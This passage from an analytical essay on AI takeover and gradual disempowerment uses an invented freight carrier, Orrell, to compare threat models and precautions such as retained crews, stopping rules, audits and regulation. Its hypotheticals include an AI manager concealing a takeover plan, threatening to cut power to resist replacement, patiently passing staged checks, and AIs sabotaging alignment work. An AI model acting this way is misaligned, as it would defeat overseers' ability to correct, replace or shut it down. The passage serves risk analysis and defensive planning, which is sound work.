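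| Force or refusal? | Refusal | None | Refusal | Refusal by one AI of three |
| Result | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment | AI takeover | Attempted takeover |

Preparation is hardest to detect in the late-motive history, because for seven years there is none. An auditor who could read the manager's mind perfectly in the fifth year would correctly clear it. The update itself might have been harmless. Perhaps the board told the manager to make Orrell the region's largest carrier within five years, and the updated model worked out that a successor might miss the target. Its goal would at first be only to stay in place, much as in Carlsmith's footnote, and it would discover that it already had the generators and robots to do so. A warehouse without aisles may stand for 30 years, but a clean test result applies only to the model on the day of the test.

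In the mixed history, the outcome depends on what the other two AIs do. When the board votes, the power manager threatens to cut off the depots. The warehouse manager still obeys the board and could move freight to sites with an ordinary grid connection. Bales mentions a similar possibility on a larger scale, in which AIs that respect human flourishing develop safeguards against those that don't. Carlsmith points out that AIs with different values would have to share the gains from a joint takeover, which makes it less attractive to each of them. The reader who favoured lawful trade expected any war over control of the world to have humans and AIs on both sides.

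But a loyal AI can protect Orrell only if it can act without the disloyal one. If all three managers run on computers that the power manager supplies, the power manager can switch the other two off. Their honest work also helps it, because the warehouses they filled make its threat serious. An assessor would therefore learn more from asking the four questions about each function than from asking them about "the AI".

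### Can everyone lose power if AI is aligned?

The unplanned history assumes that people can lose control to AIs that do roughly as they are told. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might help small groups seize power, disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on either misaligned AI or power concentrating among a few humans. He can imagine every human losing power even though researchers have solved technical alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This estimate doesn't cover milder misalignment, or cases where most people lose power and a few keep it.

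Davidson's economic argument is that people who stop earning wages can still own things. Suppose a country's yearly income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. AI triples the total to 300 and wages fall to zero, so all the income goes to owners. If those owners are human, humans still have all the income, and a 50 percent tax would raise 150 to share out, two and a half times what workers used to earn. Davidson adds that even if AIs earned wages, competition among copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, leaving them nothing to save.

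Kulveit replied in the comments that this makes people depend much more heavily on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now, since property has always needed enforcement. A co-author answered that someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. In the example, the workers once received 60 because employers needed them, and would now receive 150 under a law that a government could repeal. The answer shows that most people would become vulnerable, but not that the people running the government would lose power too. Davidson agrees that most people could lose out in this way, and calls it power concentration.

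So Davidson and Kulveit disagree largely about the few humans at the top. Davidson can't see why a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies would compete so hard that they all lost control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. Kulveit thinks this misdescribes how large institutions work, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. An AI loyal to a government as an institution could leave every official rubber-stamping the AI's decisions. The alternative is an AI loyal to the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson wonders why officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goal of protecting its people.

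Another co-author suggested that a leader might knowingly choose a hundred years of wealth and power even if an AI would then take over the leader's domain and do as it pleased. Each leader who accepted this would put pressure on the others, since those who refused might not keep enough power to matter later. Davidson replied that the story must involve misalignment, because a leader could instead hand over to an AI that represented human interests. The co-author disagreed, but said the greater worry was that competition would stop people from using aligned AI because it would perform much worse than misaligned AI.

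An imagined contest between two teams shows where the two sides disagree. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment expects the first team to win, with no humans in control of it. A sceptic replies that an aligned AI could compete just as hard and let its humans decide how to use the winnings, so the condition would put the second team at almost no disadvantage. The sceptic is right if humans only need to make that final decision. If they also insist on understanding decisions along the way, as Orrell's board did when it reviewed large quotes, the second team could lose because of the condition.

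Davidson also doubts that AIs would stay partly misaligned for long. Companies could have millions of superintelligent AIs work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If those AIs were fairly well aligned, they would make their successors better aligned, but badly misaligned AIs might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary takeover. He then tried to make the best case against his own view. In it, hundreds of companies sell flattering AIs, people adopt ideologies that excuse what the AIs are doing, and anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use an AI that diverts more than 99 percent of what it produces to its own ends. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, though changes on that scale still seemed unlikely.

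Kulveit's side had also objected that Davidson's standard for "aligned" was too high. In a common sense of the word, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks such an AI could still take part in gradual disempowerment. Davidson granted that competition might push people to hand power to AIs that were not aligned well enough. By the end, some of the disagreement was about whether to call that outcome misalignment or disempowerment. The choice of term makes little difference for Orrell, because the manager in the unplanned history follows instructions either way.

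### How kings lost their power

Kulveit compared future human leaders to the British monarch. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a good deal of say over how the money was spent. Officials still collect it in the king's name, but he now has almost no control over it.

A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AIs overthrowing some governments by force and the rest then surrendering, which is closer to a takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

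The same commenter conceded that persuasion had also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to believe in giving ordinary people more power. AI-made culture might likewise persuade people to hand over control, although humans who wanted to keep it could use AI to make equally engaging material. Another commenter pointed out that medieval kings had depended on their nobles all along. The lords needed a royal court to settle their disputes, which justified the king's rule, but kings lost that justification as they gathered real power.

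The history partly supports each side. Other people acquired money, arms and arguments over several centuries before a few violent confrontations settled who was in charge. In terms of the four questions, reversal had become difficult long before anyone refused an order. An assessor who saw only the confrontations would call this a seizure of power, while one who saw only the preceding century might call it gradual disempowerment.

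### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a broader term, loss of control, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so widely for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens. The report's section on loss of control covers only the active kind, and the report discusses some related risks under the heading of human autonomy.

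Orrell's unplanned history is a passive loss of control, and the planned one ends in an active loss. In the late-motive history, a passive loss becomes active in the eighth year. The report's account of what active loss requires helps explain how. An AI must have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them harmfully, and work in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting depends on how critical the AI's work is, what it can access and what it has permission to do. People who hand over functions one at a time increase all three, whether or not any AI has harmful tendencies. After seven years of ordinary growth, Orrell's manager already has the opportunity and needs only the motive and the capabilities.

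One of Kulveit's co-authors wrote in an online discussion of their paper that gradual disempowerment was interesting largely because it increases the risk of takeover, much as races between developers do, and that the paper hadn't explained this relationship well. The co-author added that the others might not agree. On the co-author's view, a long passive decline is dangerous even if Davidson is right that it would rarely disempower everyone by itself.

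Writers on AI risk have not always treated gradual loss of control as a separate category. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, define takeover as AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards making the most consequential decisions about the future, which does not require them to seize power. They compare seven scenarios by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. One of the seven is the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which Bales would not call a takeover because no AI actively seizes power. Estimates of the chance of "AI takeover" are therefore hard to compare unless the forecasters say whether they count a loss of control without a seizure.

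### What depends on the difference

Who is to blame depends heavily on which history is true. In the planned history, Orrell's directors could fairly say that the manager deceived them, and the developer would have to explain how it came to sell such a model. In the unplanned history, nobody deceived anyone. The directors, their competitors and their regulators all made a series of reasonable decisions without considering the total effect. A court might find nobody responsible, or it might find several thousand people responsible. In the late-motive history, whoever released the update shares the blame with the directors who had left themselves unable to refuse it.

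The warning signs differ too. A manager that plans a takeover has a reason to hide its plan, but tests of the model might uncover it. A manager with no plan would answer honestly if the board asked how many dispatchers could still do their jobs, but the danger is that nobody asks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for people to notice before they have given up their authority. Davidson expects the slow pace to help, because people could study the problem as it developed and respond to it better than they could today. Both could be right, since a national statistics office might record a decline that no single board noticed.

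Clarke and Martin found that in their slower scenarios, the further the AIs' goals are from what people want, the more visible accidents there should be before the point of no return, but the sooner that point comes. This makes it harder to count on early warning. An AI trained only to maximise output might poison a river early on and alarm everyone. One trained to keep human observers satisfied would cause fewer visible accidents and could go on much longer before anyone objected.

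The two cases can also require opposite remedies. If the manager isn't planning a takeover, the board could reasonably ask it to write the handover plan and train the new dispatchers. If it is, that request would reveal the board's intentions and let the manager choose its own replacements. Aligning the model better would fix the planned case but might do nothing for the unplanned one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that much of the work against gradual loss of control comes after the technology is developed, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs. Recovery is also harder after a takeover. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers a system that resists correction qualitatively harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

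The distinction matters much less to a director voting on a warehouse without aisles, because the building will make Orrell harder to take back whether the manager has a plan, forms one in the eighth year or never forms one. The director has to vote before anyone knows which of these is true.

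## Choosing precautions when intentions cannot be known

Orrell's directors must decide this year how much more their AI manager may run, without knowing its motives. They can still limit the harm a hostile manager could do. For each precaution, they need to know how much harm it would prevent if the manager turned on them and how much it would cost if the manager never did. Some precautions would also help after a software fault, a hack or the developer's bankruptcy, so a director who thinks takeover is far-fetched might still vote for them.

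### Authority in stages

The board's first decision is how much to hand over at once. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, suggests that a company first ask whether it needs a repetitive task at all, since dropping the task may be less risky than giving it to an agent. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also recommend starting with low-risk tasks, adding more gradually, and never giving agents unrestricted access to critical systems. Singapore's government published similar advice in January 2026. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, it includes limits on an agent's tools and data, and "significant checkpoints" where a human must approve the next step.

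Orrell's board could let the manager order up to $10,000 of fuel a day for six months, then up to $50,000 a day for the next six, and remove the limit after a year. If the manager was careless or struck early, it would do its damage while the limit was low. But if full control of fuel buying would save $50,000 a month and the limits allowed half of that, Orrell would give up $300,000 in savings over the year.

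A patient misaligned manager would pass every stage. Stages also do little against gradual disempowerment if the board grants more authority after each good year, because they only delay the outcome by a few years. A better test for promotion would require human staff to run the fuel desk for a week without the manager's help before the manager is given the warehouses. This would show whether Orrell could take back the authority it had already handed over, which matters whatever the manager wants.

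### People who can take the work back

Suppose that every large carrier in the country runs on the same model as Orrell, and the government has good reason to switch it off. Human crews would need 60 days to restart the freight network, but the shops and factories that depend on it hold only 20 days of stock, so they would have nothing to sell or work with for 40 days. A minister could sign the order, but switching the AI off would not be a real option. It would be one if the carriers had kept enough trained crews to restart the network in 15 days, before the stock ran out.

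| Situation | Days to restart | Days of stock | Days without goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crews kept | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Trained crews kept | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Crews kept but out of practice | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Trained crews kept, but customers hold less stock | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The situation in the last row could arise without any decision by the carriers. If AI made deliveries more reliable, customers would save money by holding less stock, and the crews would become too slow even though they were as good as before.

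A partial restart can also be enough. Suppose crews could move half the usual freight from day 10. Customers would then have 10 days of stock left, which would last until day 30 because they would use it at half the normal rate. The carriers would have a month to restore full service, and might need far fewer people on the payroll.

The crews would need their own passwords, customer lists and depot keys, because a hostile manager could lock them out. The board should also time the restart in a drill with the manager disconnected, rather than ask the manager for an estimate.

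Keeping crews helps against both outcomes. It removes the protection an AI gets from people's dependence on it, and it keeps some people skilled enough to run the network and bargain over how it runs. Keeping crews would not stop an AI that could defend itself by force.

### Who pays for the crews

Suppose Orrell needs 60 people for the crews at $80,000 each, or $4.8 million a year. That is 4 percent of its revenue and most of its $6 million profit. If the board had to switch off the manager, the crews would save the company $40 million. On these invented figures, the crews are worth the money to Orrell only if the chance of needing them is above 12 percent a year.

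Orrell's customers would lose much more than Orrell if freight stopped. If the crews would also save customers $400 million, the total benefit is $440 million, and the crews are worth paying for if the chance of a stoppage is above about 1.1 percent a year. At 3 percent, the country would gain from keeping them but Orrell's shareholders would lose money, so an honest board acting in the company's interest would let them go.

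Customers could pay through a 4 percent surcharge, but each would prefer that the others paid. They could instead protect themselves by holding more stock. If Orrell carries $2 billion of goods a year, another 40 days of stock would tie up about $220 million. At a carrying cost of 8 percent, that would cost $17.5 million a year, more than three times as much as the crews.

A government could require every carrier to keep crews, which would raise all their costs together, or it could fund a public reserve from taxes, as it does for fire brigades. A shared reserve would be cheaper, because ten carriers whose systems fail at different times could split the cost of one crew, at $480,000 each. But if all ten ran on the same model and had to switch it off on the same day, nine would have no crew.

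### More than one model

Orrell could buy its pricing, warehouse and power systems from three developers. If each model had a 1 percent chance of being misaligned, and these chances were independent, the chance that all three were misaligned would be one in a million. The chance that at least one was misaligned would rise to about 3 percent. Orrell would be more likely to have trouble with at least one system, but much less likely to lose all three at once.

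This is a good trade only if each system has computers and electricity that the others cannot cut off. The chances are also probably not fully independent, because developers train their models in similar ways. Orrell would have to pay for three contracts and for connecting three systems, and it might have to use a weaker model for some jobs. It would get almost no protection against gradual disempowerment, because three obedient AIs can replace as many dispatchers as one can.

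No single company can limit how much of an industry one model runs, so a regulator would have to do it. If a model that ran 60 percent of the country's freight had to be switched off, the remaining carriers would need to move two and a half times their usual load. If the limit were 20 percent, they would need to move only a quarter more, which they might manage by running trucks at night.

The limit would force some companies to use a model other than the best one. The regulator would also have to define "one model". Counting every new version as a different model would let a developer avoid the limit by releasing versions with trivial changes, while counting all versions as one would group models that behave as differently as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The limit would help prevent a takeover by one model. It would also help prevent power concentration, since no developer could threaten to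 stop most of the country's trucks. But five models with 20 percent each could still leave people with no say in how freight moves.

### Audits and a stopping point

An outside auditor may learn little about a patient manager's aims, but she can measure Orrell's exposure fairly well. She could time the restart drill, count the decisions nobody reviews, and check the manager's records against the suppliers' own. These checks help against both outcomes. They require fees, staff time, and outside access to Orrell's systems. If Orrell chooses and pays the auditor, she has a reason to go easy on it.

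Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, reviews proposals to measure how much influence humans are losing and asks what anyone would do if they found a problem. One option is to decide on the response beforehand. For example, Orrell's board could resolve to hand nothing more over to the manager once a drill shows that restarting would take longer than 15 days.

Sabien's essay for MIRI gives the reason to choose the number early. While AI is weak, people can say it is too soon for a shutdown. When it might be dangerous, experts will still disagree, and some will argue that one more step is surely safe and point to its benefits. By the time the danger is clear, lives and livelihoods will depend on the system. A board that had already settled on 15 days would at least not have to restart that argument at every meeting.

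The rule would sometimes block a harmless and profitable expansion. Directors could also repeal it as easily as they passed it, so the bank might write it into the loan agreement. The rule applies when a change would be hard to undo, whether or not anyone suspects the manager, so it works against both takeover and gradual disempowerment.

### How precautions fail

Human approval can become a formality. A manager at Orrell who has to approve 600 purchases in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. Mowshowitz doubts that oversight is worth much when the overseers don't understand what is happening, know they can't make good decisions, and expect to lose their jobs if they slow things down. He also expects many people to agree to be an AI's "sock puppet", signing whatever it decides. A rule that requires a human signature would then provide little oversight.

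Alarms can fail in a similar way. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of the manager's orders a day and only one flag in 1,000 points to a real problem. The staff would see about one real problem every 20 working days, and by then most of them would be dismissing flags unread. Cutting the number to five a day would give them time to read each flag, but some real problems would no longer trigger one. The board could test the review by planting faulty orders. If the staff stopped only 6 out of 20, the board would know that they were missing most faulty orders.

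Rivals may also skip the precautions. A carrier without spare crews could charge 4 percent less than Orrell and take its customers. Mowshowitz thinks coordinating to limit the use of AI would be much harder than coordinating to pause its development, because the restrictions would have to reach far more people and activities, and countries would be competing as well as companies. This objection is strongest against expensive precautions, such as a limit on the best model's share of an industry, and weaker against a weekend drill, which costs too little to decide who wins a contract.

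### Whether precautions can wait

Sabien's essay contains the strongest argument against waiting. He grants that people could physically shut down AI, just as they could turn off the internet for three days. But he can't name any authority that the left and right would both trust, or that the English-speaking countries, Europe, Russia and China would all follow. Opponents of a shutdown could point to its real costs, which would rise with each stronger system.

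According to Sabien, an outcry over lost productivity and risks to life ended the plan for a blackout in Edison's memory. Herbert Hoover (1931), in his *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, gave only the risk to life as a reason. He had found on inquiry that stopping the generators would be "a great peril to life", because fire protection, water supplies, lifts and hospitals needed electricity.

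Hoover's account supports Sabien's claim about dependence better than the one about politics. Officials turned down a dangerous gesture that had no practical benefit, so their refusal is weak evidence of what they would have done in an emergency. The danger also depended on the backup power available. If every hospital and waterworks had been able to run on its own generators for a minute, Hoover might have given a different answer.

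Sabien also cites two blackouts. By his figures, the one that began in New York in 2003 lasted 29 hours, affected some 50 million people and killed as many as 90, while about 700 died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. Both accidents caught people unprepared, so they are a poor guide to the harm from a planned shutdown with crews standing by, but they better indicate what would happen if a government had to switch off a vital AI with no fallback.

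He concludes that nobody should expect a timely shutdown without "coordination structures that do not presently exist", but he wants people to start building them now. Retained crews and agreed stopping points would be a modest start. If they worked, unplugging AI would not have to become more disruptive with every new system.

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that some of this work can wait. He agrees that the risk of takeover is urgent, because powerful AIs may already be resisting any response by the time the danger is apparent. But he thinks gradual disempowerment would leave people time to respond, and they could use AI to help. If everyone were losing power, they would all have a very strong reason to act. He also expects coordination to be manageable, since there are few leading countries and big AI companies.

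This advice depends on knowing which of the two Orrell's board faces, and the directors can't find that out. They also need to be able to act when the problem appears. Suppose crews could restart the network in 10 days when the handover began, but every year without practice adds another 10. After one year, a restart would take 20 days, which is as long as the stock lasts. If a problem became obvious after five years, a restart would take 60 days, and the country would have lost the option of switching off four years earlier.

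The gradual process may also be fast. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that it could take 5 to 10 years in total, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. Davidson's advice suits measures that people could adopt just as well later, such as a tax on AI companies' revenue, which a legislature could design better once it knew who was earning what. It is poor advice for trained crews, because their skills would disappear during the wait.

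Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI may be good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A well-aligned AI might run things better and even give people more effective control over what happens. He compares some human decision-making in a world with such an AI to letting a 10-year-old make the big decisions. Caution can cause large losses. If Sabien's imaginary hospital, which saves 100 more patients a week with AI, waited a year for better evidence about its system, 5,200 people would die who could have been saved.

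That is a strong reason to use the AI and to avoid making doctors second-guess every decision it gets right, but a much weaker reason to stop training doctors who could work without it. The hospital could save the extra patients and keep a fallback if someone paid for both. Some gains come from removing people altogether, as with Orrell's tightly packed warehouses, and in those cases the board has to choose between the gains and the fallback. Davidson's case for going ahead assumes strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. The board could relax its stopping rule if such evidence arrived, whereas rebuilding a workforce after a mistake would take years.

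### The rules in 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, and override or reverse their output. People must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when such oversight is effective, and that testing for it will be complex.

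No company has to meet this duty yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as managing workers and running critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so a delay in the technical standards would not move them. But the rules generally apply to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, so a company that installs an AI manager before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to comply.

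Even if Orrell had depots in the EU, much of its manager's work would probably fall outside the duty. In the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance, AI is high-risk when it serves as a safety component, such as a system that controls traffic lights, but not when it only analyses traffic flow, forecasts electricity demand or predicts when equipment will need maintenance.

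Managing staff is different because, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the draft guidelines treat AI as high-risk if it monitors workers, including freelancers, or assigns them tasks based on their behaviour. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a human's formal responsibility for the final decision does not by itself exempt a system that heavily influences the outcome. This is a sensible way to handle cases where a human approves decisions in name only. However, if Orrell replaced its warehouse clerks with robots, the manager would have no clerks to supervise, and that ground for oversight would disappear.

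Even full compliance with Article 14 would not solve the freight problem. The article requires a way to bring the AI to a safe halt, which Orrell could provide with a working stop button. But people could press it without serious disruption only if enough crews were available and customers held enough stock, and Article 14 doesn't mention either.

The American arrangement is voluntary and applies to developers. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should monitor a model's alignment and abilities, and keep it from hacking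 into other systems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Two auditors could therefore approve models that passed very different tests, and Orrell's bank would have trouble comparing the models.

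An auditor under the accord would examine the company that made Orrell's model, not the companies that use it. The EU's duty applies to each system separately, and Delaware's draft law would not make public which model ran each company. None of these rules limits the share of an economy that one model may run, or requires anyone to measure it. Every developer and carrier could comply while one model managed 60 percent of a country's freight and nobody had checked how long people would need to get the trucks running without it.
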